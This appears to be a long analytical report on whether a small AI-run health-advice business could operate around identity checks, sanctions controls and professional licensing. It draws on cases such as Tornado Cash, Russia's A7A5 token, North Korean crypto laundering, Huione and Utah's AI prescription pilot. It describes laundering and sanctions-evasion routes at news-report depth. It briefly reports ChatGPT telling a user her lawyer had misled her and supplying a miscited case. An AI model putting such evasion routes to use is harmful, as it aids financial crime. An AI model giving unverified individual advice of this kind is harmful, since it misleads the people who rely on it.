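Storm's retrial on the two open charges is due to begin on April 26, 2027, and he could get up to 40 years in prison if a jury convicts him on both, according to CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash*, a Swiss report. He has also asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to overturn his existing conviction. She heard arguments in April 2026 and had not ruled when she set the retrial date. His lawyers rely on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision about an internet provider whose customers had infringed copyright. The Court held that the provider wasn't liable merely for knowing about the infringement. To be liable, it would have had to intend the infringement, for example by encouraging it or designing its service for it.

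The government failed to close the pools, but it made them harder to use and put one of their builders at risk of many years in prison. That risk may deter other developers, but it doesn't change existing programs. Bitcoin Fog was easier to stop because Sterlingov ran it himself, and it ceased operating after his arrest.

Money from a mixer also has to be spent or cashed out somewhere. Even after the court's ruling, an exchange that sees a deposit came from Tornado Cash can refuse it or ask the customer to explain it.

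### Payment systems for AI agents

Since 2025, card networks and technology firms have built ways for AI agents to make payments. Most of these payment methods start with a person whom a bank or payment company has already identified.

| System | Who stands behind the payment | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | A cardholder, whom her bank has identified | Spending limits and conditions that she sets |
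| Mastercard Agent Pay | A cardholder, through a registered agent | Permissions that she sets |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | A user who signs a digital "mandate" | The price and conditions in the mandate |
| Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens | A buyer with a stored payment method | One seller, a maximum amount and an expiry date |
| Coinbase's x402 | Whoever controls a wallet | The wallet's balance, or a budget set by the developer |

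With the first four, a bank or payment company can usually trace the agent's purchase to a customer, but this doesn't prove that the customer wanted that particular purchase. Google's mandate is meant to help with disputes over this by giving the seller a signed record of what the user allowed.

Sellers using x402, which Coinbase launched in May 2025, require only a valid payment from the buyer. When an AI agent requests data, the website replies with the price and the code 402, an old web signal for "payment required." The agent then signs a stablecoin payment and gets the data, according to iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins*. It needs no card or bank account. The seller may still be a known business, because Coinbase has to know which companies use its business accounts. Those companies have been able to take payments from AI agents since August 2026,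 according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents* (2026).

The split between card and cryptocurrency payments isn't fixed either. TRM Labs' *Who's Actually Paying?* describes a separate protocol from Stripe and Tempo that lets machines pay for services such as computing. Dune, a blockchain data firm, reports that Visa has been testing a tool that lets an agent pay by card from a programmer's command line.

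x402 has produced a very large number of very small payments. TRM Labs counted 198.9 million since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million in all, or 26 cents each on average. Chainalysis, another firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that more than 87 percent of the payments it studied were for ten cents or less, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. The group's $2,000 rent is about 7,500 times the average x402 payment.

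Even these figures probably exaggerate how much AI agents buy. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, argue that the number of payments can't measure adoption because anyone who benefits from a high count can inflate it. TFTC, a bitcoin news site, reports that some early growth came from people buying a joke cryptocurrency called PING. It also reports Coinbase's own estimate of about 69,000 active agents in April 2026. PYMNTS's *Stablecoin Weekly* calls autonomous agents "a sliver" of x402 activity.

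PYMNTS also reports that USDC made up 99.6 percent of the money that moved through x402. An agent can open a wallet without anyone's permission, but nearly all the money it is likely to use there is USDC, which Circle can freeze.

### If the landlord took stablecoins

People who expect the off-ramp to become unnecessary point out that a holder needs it only for bills she can't pay in stablecoins. Suppose the health service takes in 20,000 USDC a month and spends $9,000 on computing power, $6,000 on a physician, $2,000 on rent and $3,000 on taxes. If only the computing supplier accepts USDC, the group must convert the other 11,000 into dollars. If the physician and the landlord accept it too, the group must convert only the 3,000 for taxes.

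A group that relies on AI agents is well placed to benefit from this change. It spends much of its money on computing power, data and the use of AI models, and sellers of these were among the first to accept payments from agents. It also spends little on wages, which would be hard to pay in tokens.

But the landlord may have a mortgage to pay in dollars. If he accepts USDC from the group, he has to convert it, and his exchange may ask where it came from. He would then have a reason to find out who his tenants are, even if the law didn't require it. If more suppliers accept stablecoins, the money can circulate longer before anyone has to explain its source, but eventually someone will want dollars to pay taxes or a lender.

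The group also has to collect money from its customers. Most people who want health advice would expect to pay by card. Those who wanted to pay in USDC would usually have to buy it from an exchange that had verified their identity.

PYMNTS argues that stablecoins are spreading by becoming part of ordinary finance instead of replacing it. Mastercard, for example, is adding them to the network that already links banks and shops. If that is right, a landlord who accepts stablecoins will probably use a processor that checks his identity and pays him in dollars, so the payment will still depend on an off-ramp even if the tenant never sees it.

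Wider use of stablecoins would also give their issuers more influence. The group could avoid these issuers by asking for bitcoin, but then a fall in its price could leave the group unable to pay the rent. Some stablecoins have no single company behind them and are backed by other cryptocurrencies. USDC has at times made up much of the backing for Dai, the best-known of these, so Dai's holders depended partly on USDC's issuer, Circle.

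For a business that rents an office and pays taxes, cryptocurrency mostly delays the identity check rather than avoiding it, which supports the view that a human must always be accountable. That view is weaker for software that only buys and sells online, since an agent can do this from a wallet whose owner nobody has identified. The evidence on freezes supports the view that these checks burden the weak, because an honest holder of a small sum may not be able to afford to get it back. It would be strong evidence that cryptocurrency can replace a bank account if a company paid its staff, landlord and main suppliers for a year or more in tokens that nobody could freeze, without an identified person handling the money for it.

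## What sanctions evasion shows about financial controls

Sanctions are the strictest financial controls governments impose, because they can forbid banks and companies from having any dealings with a listed country, firm or person. Russia, North Korea and Iran have still evaded them to move billions of dollars. But these are states with their own territory and police, so their success doesn't mean the three people in Ohio could do the same.

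### Russia's oil and the A7 network

In December 2022, the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their firms from shipping or insuring Russian crude oil that sold for more than $60 a barrel. Russia moved much of its oil onto older tankers that didn't depend on Western insurers. Shipping then cost more, and buyers demanded discounts because they knew Russia had fewer customers to choose from. Suppose a barrel would fetch $70 without sanctions, the buyer demands $10 off, and the extra shipping costs $4. Russia still gets $56, which is well above the cost of pumping the oil.

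Russian companies also need to pay suppliers abroad, but many foreign banks avoid them. In late 2024 the Russian state bank Promsvyazbank and Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan businessman, set up a payment network called A7. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) describes how A7 uses "subagents," companies in third countries that use false trade documents to make payments look like ordinary business.

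A7 claimed in January 2026 to be handling payments worth 7.5 trillion rubles ($89.5 billion), equal to about 13 percent of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. The Insider estimates that more than $17 billion went through the subagents between January 2025 and June 2026. A7 has a reason to look big to customers, and its figure may include payments that used no subagent. Neither figure measures Russia's profit, because most of the money presumably paid for goods.

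A7 also has its own stablecoin, A7A5, which is worth one ruble. CVJ.CH's *A7A5*, which draws on an account by the tracing firm TRM Labs, describes how importers use it to pay suppliers. A Russian importer deposits rubles at Promsvyazbank, receives tokens from Old Vector, a company in Kyrgyzstan, and sends them to a supplier abroad. The supplier swaps the tokens for USDT on Grinex, an exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan, then sells the USDT for local money. No sanctioned bank takes part in the cross-border payment, but the method works only while somebody is willing to trade USDT for A7A5.

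Grinex replaced Garantex, an exchange that had lost its Estonian license in 2022 and received millions of dollars from ransomware gangs. In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's web domain and froze more than $26 million, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Prosecutors charged two of its executives, and India reportedly arrested one of them. But the US Treasury says Garantex's officers then formed Grinex and used A7A5 to return customers' frozen money, as Finance Magnates' *US Sanctions Russia's Crypto Exchange, Executives Over $100 Million in Illicit Transactions* reports.

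The United States sanctioned Grinex, Old Vector and A7 in August 2025. Britain acted too, and said the token's Kyrgyz infrastructure had moved $9.3 billion in four months. In response, Kyrgyzstan's president warned both countries not to politicize the economy, according to The Hacker News (2025). Grinex kept operating until April 2026, when hackers stole more than 1 billion rubles (about $12 million) from its customers and it went offline. The theft was smaller than the Garantex freeze, but it seems to have harmed Grinex more than eight months of sanctions did.

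### What the totals measure

Published estimates of how well sanctions worked against A7A5 differ widely. Money.bg's *Крипто криза*, a Bulgarian news report, cites the tracing firm Elliptic's finding that the token's transaction volume had fallen by 96 percent by the end of July 2026, a week after the EU banned dealings with another 14 crypto platforms. But CoinGeek's *Will Iran follow Russia’s stablecoin-sanctions playbook?* reports a finding by CertiK, a blockchain security firm, that the number of wallets holding A7A5 rose from 13,000 in February 2025 to 29,000 in May 2026 and that no round of sanctions visibly slowed the growth.

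Both findings could be right, since CertiK's data ended before the EU acted in July. The two firms also counted different things. Someone who stops trading A7A5 still counts as a holder until she gets rid of her tokens.

Dollar totals are harder to interpret. CertiK found that A7A5 had handled over $110 billion in its first year, but that figure counts every transfer. A token worth a dollar that moves 50 times adds $50, even if one company owns all the wallets it passes through. On May 14, 2026, weeks after the theft from Grinex, holders moved 102.7 billion tokens, worth about $1.3 billion. The main exchange was offline, so much of that may have been the network moving its own tokens around.

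Elliptic, TRM Labs and similar firms sell cryptocurrency tracing tools to banks, exchanges and governments, so large estimates of crime are good for business. They usually have to infer who owns an address from payment patterns and private information, which outsiders can't easily check. They also can't see deals settled in cash. Official figures often have the same limits, because governments use these firms' data.

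### What North Korea stole and what it kept

On February 21, 2025, a North Korean hacking team called TraderTraitor stole about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. It was the largest known cryptocurrency theft at the time. A United Nations panel tracked North Korea's sanctions evasion until Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in 2024. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments, now does this work. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) reports that North Korea stole at least $2.84 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025. The US State Department later raised the total for 2025 alone to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

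The thieves typically swap stolen tokens for bitcoin and other tokens that no issuer can freeze, and move them through mixers and between blockchains. Near the end they convert them into USDT and hand it to brokers, mostly in China, who keep a share and pay out the rest in ordinary currency.

The MSMT reports that North Korea had cashed out all the Bybit money by September 2025, an average of more than $200 million a month. It attributes this claim to a member government and gives no breakdown. It also values each theft on the day it happened, without accounting for brokers' shares, later price changes or seizures. North Korea therefore probably kept less than the $1.46 billion stolen, but the MSMT doesn't estimate how much less.

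A smaller theft shows how far apart the two amounts can be. In March 2024 a developer at Munchables, an online game, who was probably a North Korean working under a false identity, took about 17,400 ether, then worth $62.5 million. The thieves managed to cash out $6,220:

$6,220 ÷ $62,500,000 = 0.0001, or about one cent for every $100 stolen.

The game ran on a small blockchain called Blast. The fast services for moving ether off Blast accepted at most 3 ether at a time, so moving all the stolen ether that way would have taken more than 5,800 publicly visible transfers. Blast's own service had no limit but made users wait 14 days. The thieves returned the money the next day. The MSMT says the thieves knew more about writing blockchain programs than about laundering.

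TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, is much better at theft than the North Koreans in remote technology jobs. It took about 84 percent of the $1.19 billion that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) counts as stolen in 2024. Thefts that the MSMT attributes to the remote workers make up about 2 percent.

### Remote workers with other people's names

Those workers earn money mainly through wages. Most are in China, where the MSMT estimates there are 1,000 to 1,500. They apply for jobs under invented or borrowed identities, and people in other countries help them get hired and paid. Christina Chapman of Arizona kept laptops from American employers in her home so that workers overseas appeared to be in the United States. According to the Justice Department, her scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. In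 July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

AI has made this deception easier. The MSMT describes a campaign in which North Koreans created false identities with tools such as ChatGPT. Files they accidentally exposed included fake résumés and prepared answers to interview questions. But the workers still needed someone with a real address in the right country, such as Chapman, who went to prison for helping them.

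North Korea can also keep an unusually large part of what its citizens earn, while a private group that did this would soon lose its workers. A separate MSMT report in September 2026 covered North Koreans working abroad in factories and other businesses, who earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The government took nearly all of their wages, according to FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*.

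The Chinese brokers show why identifying people isn't always enough. Since 2023, MSMT members have given China the names, photographs, passport details and bank account numbers of people who convert stolen cryptocurrency for North Korea. China didn't indicate that it had acted on the information.

### Laundering for paying customers

A group without state backing might still buy access to a network someone else built. The US Treasury says Iran's central bank, its Revolutionary Guard, Hamas and cybercriminals all used one such network, A7. According to The Insider, one A7 subagent received almost $140 million while working with people in Iran's "shadow fleet" of tankers.

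Huione Group, based in Cambodia, served a broader range of customers, including North Korean hackers and the gangs behind Southeast Asia's online investment scams. It ran a payment company, a cryptocurrency exchange and an online marketplace where criminals could buy services such as laundering. FinCEN estimated in 2025 that Huione had laundered at least $4 billion since August 2021, and that October it barred American financial institutions from holding accounts for Huione, which cut the group off from direct access to dollar banking.

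Huione had already begun to change its names. Its marketplace, Huione Guarantee, became Haowang Guarantee in October 2024 after bad publicity, according to FinCEN (2026). When the messaging service Telegram reportedly banned Haowang, Haowang sent its customers to another marketplace in which it had bought a stake. Cambodia revoked the license of Huione's payment company in March 2025, but by June it had licensed a firm called H-Pay, which took over Huione's headquarters and several branches. In April 2026, Cambodia reportedly revoked H-Pay's license too.

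FinCEN expects another replacement, so in June 2026 it proposed extending the ban to any "successor entity." With no better data, it estimated the paperwork for banks by assuming a 50 percent chance that it would have to name a new successor in a given year.

These services do reach people with little money. Huione's payment company had eight branches in Cambodia, and the managers of one scam compound made H-Pay the only payment system allowed inside. But H-Pay's customers were at serious risk of losing their money when too many of them tried to withdraw it in December 2025, and a note on the door of its headquarters offered them a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan."

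Some launderers use exchanges that are open to the public. In November 2026 FinCEN prohibited American financial institutions from processing transfers to an exchange based in Seychelles. The exchange had handled at least $16.7 billion in transactions linked to illicit activity, according to *US blacklists Seychelles-based crypto exchange over North Korean laundering* (Reddy, 2026). That total is the volume of transactions and doesn't show how much the criminals kept.

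### What AI would add

The successful evaders had four advantages that a small group would need to replace.

| Advantage | Example | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| A state that protects them | China's inaction over the brokers | Nothing |
| Willing intermediaries | A7's subagents, Chapman | Makes them easier to find and false documents cheaper to write, but doesn't supply their bank accounts or addresses |
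| Large scale | TraderTraitor's share of the thefts | Does the work of more staff, but doesn't supply capital |
| Ability to bear losses | Iran, after Tether froze $344 million linked to its central bank | Lowers the wage bill, so a group can last a little longer after a loss |

AI might have warned the Munchables thieves about the transfer limits before they started, but it couldn't have removed the limits or found them a broker willing to accept $62.5 million in stolen ether.

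### A leak or a tax

One reading of these cases is that financial controls fail against anyone determined enough. Garantex and Huione both came back under new names within months, and North Korea stole more in 2025 than in 2024, even though governments knew who was responsible. Another reading is that the controls make evasion expensive. Evaders lose money to discounts, brokers' shares and asset freezes, and a state can afford those losses while a small group can't.

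Laundering services are a problem for the second reading because they let customers share the cost of the network. Three people could never build something like A7, but they might be able to pay a percentage to use it. If the percentage were low and the service reliable, even they could afford the tax.

The weak point of laundering is its reliability. Suppose the health service loses its bank account and sends its $20,000 a month through a launderer that charges 10 percent, and each monthly transfer has a 5 percent chance of vanishing because of a freeze, a theft or the launderer's collapse. At these invented rates, the group would lose 14.5 percent of its money on average, which a business with few wages to pay might survive. But over a year it would have a 46 percent chance of losing at least one whole month's income. One such loss could bankrupt the group, whereas a state that makes thousands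 of these transfers can plan around the average loss.

The group would also take on a new legal risk. Paying its suppliers through A7 would violate American sanctions even if the group had earned every dollar lawfully. Its three members live in Ohio, so American authorities can arrest them, as they did Chapman. A scam gang that is already breaking the law and operates where the police leave it alone has much less to lose by using such a service.

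This evidence mostly favors the view that financial controls burden weak actors more than strong ones. It also weakens the view that some human can always be held accountable, because governments have publicly named Shor and several of the Chinese brokers but have been unable to hold them accountable. This assessment would change if seized records from a service like Huione showed that small customers without state protection had used it for years, at a price they could afford, and had nearly always received their money.

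## Whether AI can supply services that need a professional license

The three people in Ohio would be unable to sell some of their health advice even if they gave every bank and registry their true names, because none of them has a medical license. Their problem differs from that of a sanctions evader, who has to hide who is behind a payment.

### Licenses and permits

A license to practice belongs to a qualified human, while a company can hold a permit to operate a business. A pharmacy usually needs both. Its owner gets a permit by showing that the premises, storage and records meet the state's standards, and a licensed pharmacist must be in charge of dispensing drugs.

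| What the customer gets | License to practice | Permit to operate |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The holder has a degree and has passed an examination | Inspectors have checked the premises and procedures |
| Discipline | A board can end the holder's career | An agency can close the business |
| Insurance | Often left to the professional or her employer | The state can demand insurance or a bond before opening |
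| A name to sue | The professional, for her own mistakes | The company, up to what it owns |

The money transmitter licenses that cryptocurrency exchanges need are permits in this sense. A permit suits AI better than a license does, because inspectors can test how well a service works without asking who performs it. But the owner of a closed business may be able to start another, while a doctor who loses her license loses the career she trained for.

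Licensing also costs customers money. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing raises pay by about 15 percent and cuts employment by about 29 percent. Customers valued the licensed work more, which made up for roughly 80 percent of the higher prices. Workers and customers together still lost about 12 percent of what they would have gained from the occupation without licensing. The comparison can't cover doctors or lawyers, because every state licenses them.

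Narrower studies of health care reach different conclusions. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner and colleagues, 2016) found that stricter limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's checkup by 3 to 16 percent, with no visible effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. But *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson and colleagues, 2020) found that early twentieth-century laws requiring midwives to have a license reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 percent. Nurse practitioners have graduate degrees, while many midwives at that time had little formal training. Licensing seems to help most when the service would be poor without it, and the quality of service that AI could provide without a license keeps changing.

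### Advice to one person

Unauthorized practice means providing services reserved for licensed professionals without a license. In law, the ban first applied to people who represented others in court. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because the plaintiff's unlicensed agent had signed it. The court wanted to protect clients from the "unskillfulness of pretenders." Companies later began doing legal work outside the courtroom, which increased competition for lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois barred corporations from providing legal services to customers.

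Publishing general information about the law is usually legal, but telling a particular person what to do in their own case usually requires a license. Upsolve, a nonprofit, has been contesting this restriction in New York, where it wants to train volunteers who aren't lawyers to give free advice to people sued by creditors. New York gives these defendants a one-page form with a checkbox for each defense, and a volunteer who told one of them which boxes to tick would be committing a crime.

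Upsolve argued that this violated its freedom of speech, and a federal judge at first stopped the state from enforcing the rule against it. The federal appeals court in New York set that order aside in September 2025, in an opinion by Judge Richard Sullivan. The court agreed that legal advice is speech but held that the rule doesn't target any particular message. The state therefore had to show only that the rule served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

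Judge Lewis Kaplan applied this test in March 2026 and dismissed the case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), he stressed that Upsolve could post its whole training guide online, including its advice on when to raise each defense, but could not "advise a specific person about his or her individual case." He also noted that volunteers could get an exemption by completing two semesters of law school and working in an approved program run by lawyers.

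The Supreme Court declined on March 30 to review the earlier appeals ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026). Upsolve has appealed Kaplan's decision. Shapiro and Burrus's *Amicus Brief* objects that Kaplan ruled without any evidence about whether the advice would harm anyone. *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* (2026), by Upsolve's lawyers McNamara and Sanz, cites other appeals courts that make a state produce such evidence. Two North Carolina paralegals who want to help people with court forms have raised the same issue in another appeals court. They rely on *Chiles v. Salazar*, a recent Supreme Court decision on professional speech, according to Law360's *Paralegals Take NC Legal Advice Law Challenge To 4th Circ* (2026).

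Berry and Greenberg (2026) say in *Upsolve v. James* that lawyers have historically championed rules against unlicensed legal practice to limit competition. That motive doesn't easily explain who supported New York in the case. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* lists civil legal services organizations, consumer-law experts and civil rights organizations among the state's supporters, although the NAACP backed Upsolve. The legal services organizations represent poor clients, and presumably see how bad advice harms them.

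AI makes it harder to apply the line between publishing legal information and giving individual advice. If Upsolve posts its guide, a debtor could give it to a chatbot along with the creditor's complaint and ask which boxes to tick. She would get the individual advice that a volunteer is not allowed to give her, but Upsolve would only have published a document, and the chatbot's maker might never have heard of the form.

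### Who gives the advice when a chatbot does

A court in Chicago may soon have to decide whether ChatGPT's maker is practicing law. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. Nippon alleges that a year later, after her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen the case, she asked ChatGPT whether he had "gaslit" her and got the answer that he had. She then dismissed him and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings. One cited a case called *Carr v. Gateway*, which Nippon said was invented. Law360 Pulse's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* found a real case of that name, but from a different court and on a different subject.

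In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI for unauthorized practice, among other things, and asked for $10.3 million. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT isn't a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to *OpenAI slår ifrån sig*, from the Swedish news site Realtid. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Misuse Is Users' Responsibility* (Sawicki, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that Nippon should complain about the people who misuse ChatGPT. Nippon replied that a company is responsible for its tool. It also cited OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which described AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

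Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal help while calling it a mere predictor of words. Both claims can be true, since a law book also helps people without knowing anything. But when ChatGPT reads a woman's letters from her lawyer and tells her that he has misled her, it comes much closer than a law book does to the work New York reserves for lawyers.

The case was still pending in October 2026, and it may not settle much. Nippon sued under Illinois's older statute, which the legislature wrote for unlicensed individuals, and not under the 1917 law on corporations, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. A legislature could also change the law, as Texas did in 1999. After a federal court there held that a program for writing wills and contracts amounted to practicing law, lawmakers quickly exempted such software if it carried a notice that it didn't replace a lawyer.

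The Ohio group would be easier to prosecute than OpenAI, because OpenAI sells a general tool and tells users not to rely on it in place of a professional, while the group explicitly sells health advice. A disclaimer would not help the group much if the rest of its website offered customers a diagnosis.

Advertising law adds a separate limit. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer." The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) faulted the company for not testing whether its service matched a human lawyer and not hiring lawyers to check the quality. The final order requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and bars it from advertising that a product performs like a human professional "without evidence to back it up," as the FTC put it in letters to people who commented on the case. DoNotPay could therefore make the claim again if it had the test results, but a licensing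 rule would still require a lawyer.

### Utah and Arizona

Two states have loosened the rule for legal services. Since August 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has let approved businesses try out legal services that its ordinary rules forbid, including some in which nonlawyers or software give the advice. These businesses answer to the court's regulator, which can remove them from the program. Since January 2021, Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms, but each such firm must appoint a lawyer who is responsible for its compliance, so a license holder still answers for the work.

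In the Utah program's first years, the regulator reported roughly one complaint of harm for every few thousand services. This rate is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a customer with a badly drafted will may not find out for decades. If one service in 5,000 led to a complaint and only one harmed customer in 20 complained, the true rate of harm would be one in 250. Arizona has approved more than a hundred firms, but calculating a comparable complaint rate there would also require a count of the services they provide. Neither state's record is much evidence about AI, since lawyers and trained staff did most of the work.

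### Therapy and prescriptions

In August 2025 Illinois enacted the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which bans therapy by AI. The law firm Baker Botts says therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records. Ceriotti and Fowler add that therapists need a client's informed consent to use AI with that client's information, and that violations can bring fines of up to $10,000. Therapists remain responsible for whatever the software produces.

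California's law, in force since January 2026, only bars makers and sellers of AI products from using titles or phrases that imply that the AI has a health care license. The Ohio group couldn't call its agent "Dr. Ada" there, but this law wouldn't stop the agent from giving advice.

Utah is testing whether AI can take over a task that normally needs a prescriber. In January 2026 it began a 12-month pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, such as those for high blood pressure and diabetes. The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass difficult cases to a physician. A patient uploads an ID and a selfie and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

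The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the pilot's three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after it is sent. In the third, the AI renews prescriptions largely by itself and clinicians check a random sample.

On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot because they feared the AI would authorize refills without enough clinical oversight. The state refused, pointing out that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of licensing felt blindsided. Doctors have a financial interest in who may prescribe, but the board was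 worried about the pilot's later phases, and the state's main reply applied only to the first.

A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs if a state authorized the system and the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

| Rule | Who signs | Who is liable |
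|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The therapist | The therapist, or whoever sells AI therapy without one |
| California | Nobody has to | The maker or seller, for implying that the AI has a license |
| Utah, first phase | A physician, before the pharmacy gets the renewal | Probably the physician and Doctronic |
| Utah, third phase | The AI, with clinicians checking samples | Probably Doctronic |
| Federal bill | The AI | The bill doesn't specify |

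Doctronic says it bought malpractice insurance covering the AI itself. Makers of general chatbots also face claims. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment, leading to a massive blood clot in his lungs. If suits like his succeed, a company could owe damages for bad advice whether or not giving it required a license.

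### Four hundred approvals a day

The Ohio group's most obvious solution is to hire a physician who approves what the agents write. If she reviews 400 pieces of advice a day at one minute each, the work takes her 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, and she reviews 100,000 pieces over 250 working days.

If the agents are wrong 1 percent of the time, she has four mistakes to find each day among 396 good answers. People are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images for a particular kind of object. They missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. If she also missed 30 percent, she would miss 1.2 mistakes a day, or 300 a year.

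Her results could easily be worse than the volunteers'. Most people read about 250 words in a minute, so she couldn't read a long medical history. She also couldn't catch a dangerous combination of drugs if the customer forgot to mention one of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to each patient's health record, and compared this with the information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription.

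The reviews are likely to be short, because a service can be very cheap only if a human spends little or no time on each case. If the physician costs $150 an hour, Utah's $4 fee pays for 96 seconds of her time. A careful ten-minute review would cost $25, and the group would need ten physicians to keep up.

A doctor may need only a minute to renew a blood pressure drug that a patient has taken safely for years, but nobody could check a divorce settlement that fast. A reviewer who would have approved whatever the software produced is lending a name rather than supervising. Apart from holding a medical license, a doctor who does this may be no more useful than Lu Zhang, the cook who signed company papers in Auckland for $15 each.

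Companies without a professional license already work through people who have one, even without AI. Many states don't let a company practice medicine unless physicians own it, so investors often arrange for a physician to own the practice on paper while their management company runs it. Connecticut's banking department is pursuing a firm that says it does administrative work for debt-relief lawyers. The department says the firm doesn't appear to have any connection to lawyers licensed in the state (Keller, 2026, *Conn. Banking Dept. Says Debt Servicer Lacks Key Atty Ties*). It wants $100,000 for each alleged violation, and the firm is contesting the department's authority (Law360, *Debt Co. Says Conn. Can't 'Second Guess' Law Firm Work*).

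Courts have begun to hold supervisors responsible for AI work they didn't check. Realtid reports that in May 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco fined and reprimanded a law firm partner after a junior lawyer filed a brief with invented citations. Invented citations are easy to prove because anyone can look them up, but a regulator would find it harder to show that a physician approved plausible advice without reading it.

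A regulator could test whether a clinician is carefully reviewing an AI's prescriptions by adding known mistakes to her queue. If the regulator added 50 in a month and she approved 45, her review would be giving patients little protection. A cap on daily approvals would be easier to enforce, and some states already limit how many nurse practitioners one physician may supervise. But a cap would count a blood pressure refill the same as a difficult case.

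She could instead spend ten minutes on each of 40 randomly chosen answers. Over a year she would see about 100 of the 1,000 mistakes, which is enough to learn how often the agents are wrong and to correct the causes, but the other 900 would still reach customers. A regulator can use sampling to judge whether the system is good enough, but a human doesn't review each answer, so by its third phase Utah would in effect be licensing the system.

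### Licensing the person or the system

Poor performance by AI is becoming a weaker reason to require a licensed human. In an October 2025 test of legal research by Vals AI, a firm that evaluates AI systems, several AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent, while lawyers scored 69 percent. In a Utah pilot, clinicians agreed with most of the AI recommendations they reviewed over the first five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic claims that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time (Deseret News, 2026), but this is the company's own figure, and it measures agreement with physicians rather than whether the plans are correct.

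Answering a test question is also easier than helping a customer who leaves things out. Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems. AI models working alone identified a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who asked the same models for help did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who didn't use the models. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. An exam for AI systems would still have to test them with real customers.

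Rare mistakes are harder to rule out. Utah planned for physicians to review the AI's work for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Even if none of those 250 cases involved a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases in a row without a serious error. After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence yet of benefits. It also reported that an outside test had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit.

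Supporters of licensing the system can answer that nobody watches 30,000 of a new doctor's decisions either. A state could test an AI system on far more cases than any human examination covers and require a new test whenever the company changed the model. If the system proved dangerous, the state could stop every copy with one order. But one fault could injure thousands of patients before anyone noticed, whereas a bad doctor harms only her own patients.

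The strongest argument for requiring a human license is that a doctor who might lose her career has a reason to refuse when a small group asks her to approve something doubtful. A license for an AI system would work like a permit, so an injured customer would depend on the company's insurance or capital. States can require both insurance and capital, but the insurance and the tests for a license would cost a lot of money, so a small group might no longer need a physician and still be unable to afford to enter the market.

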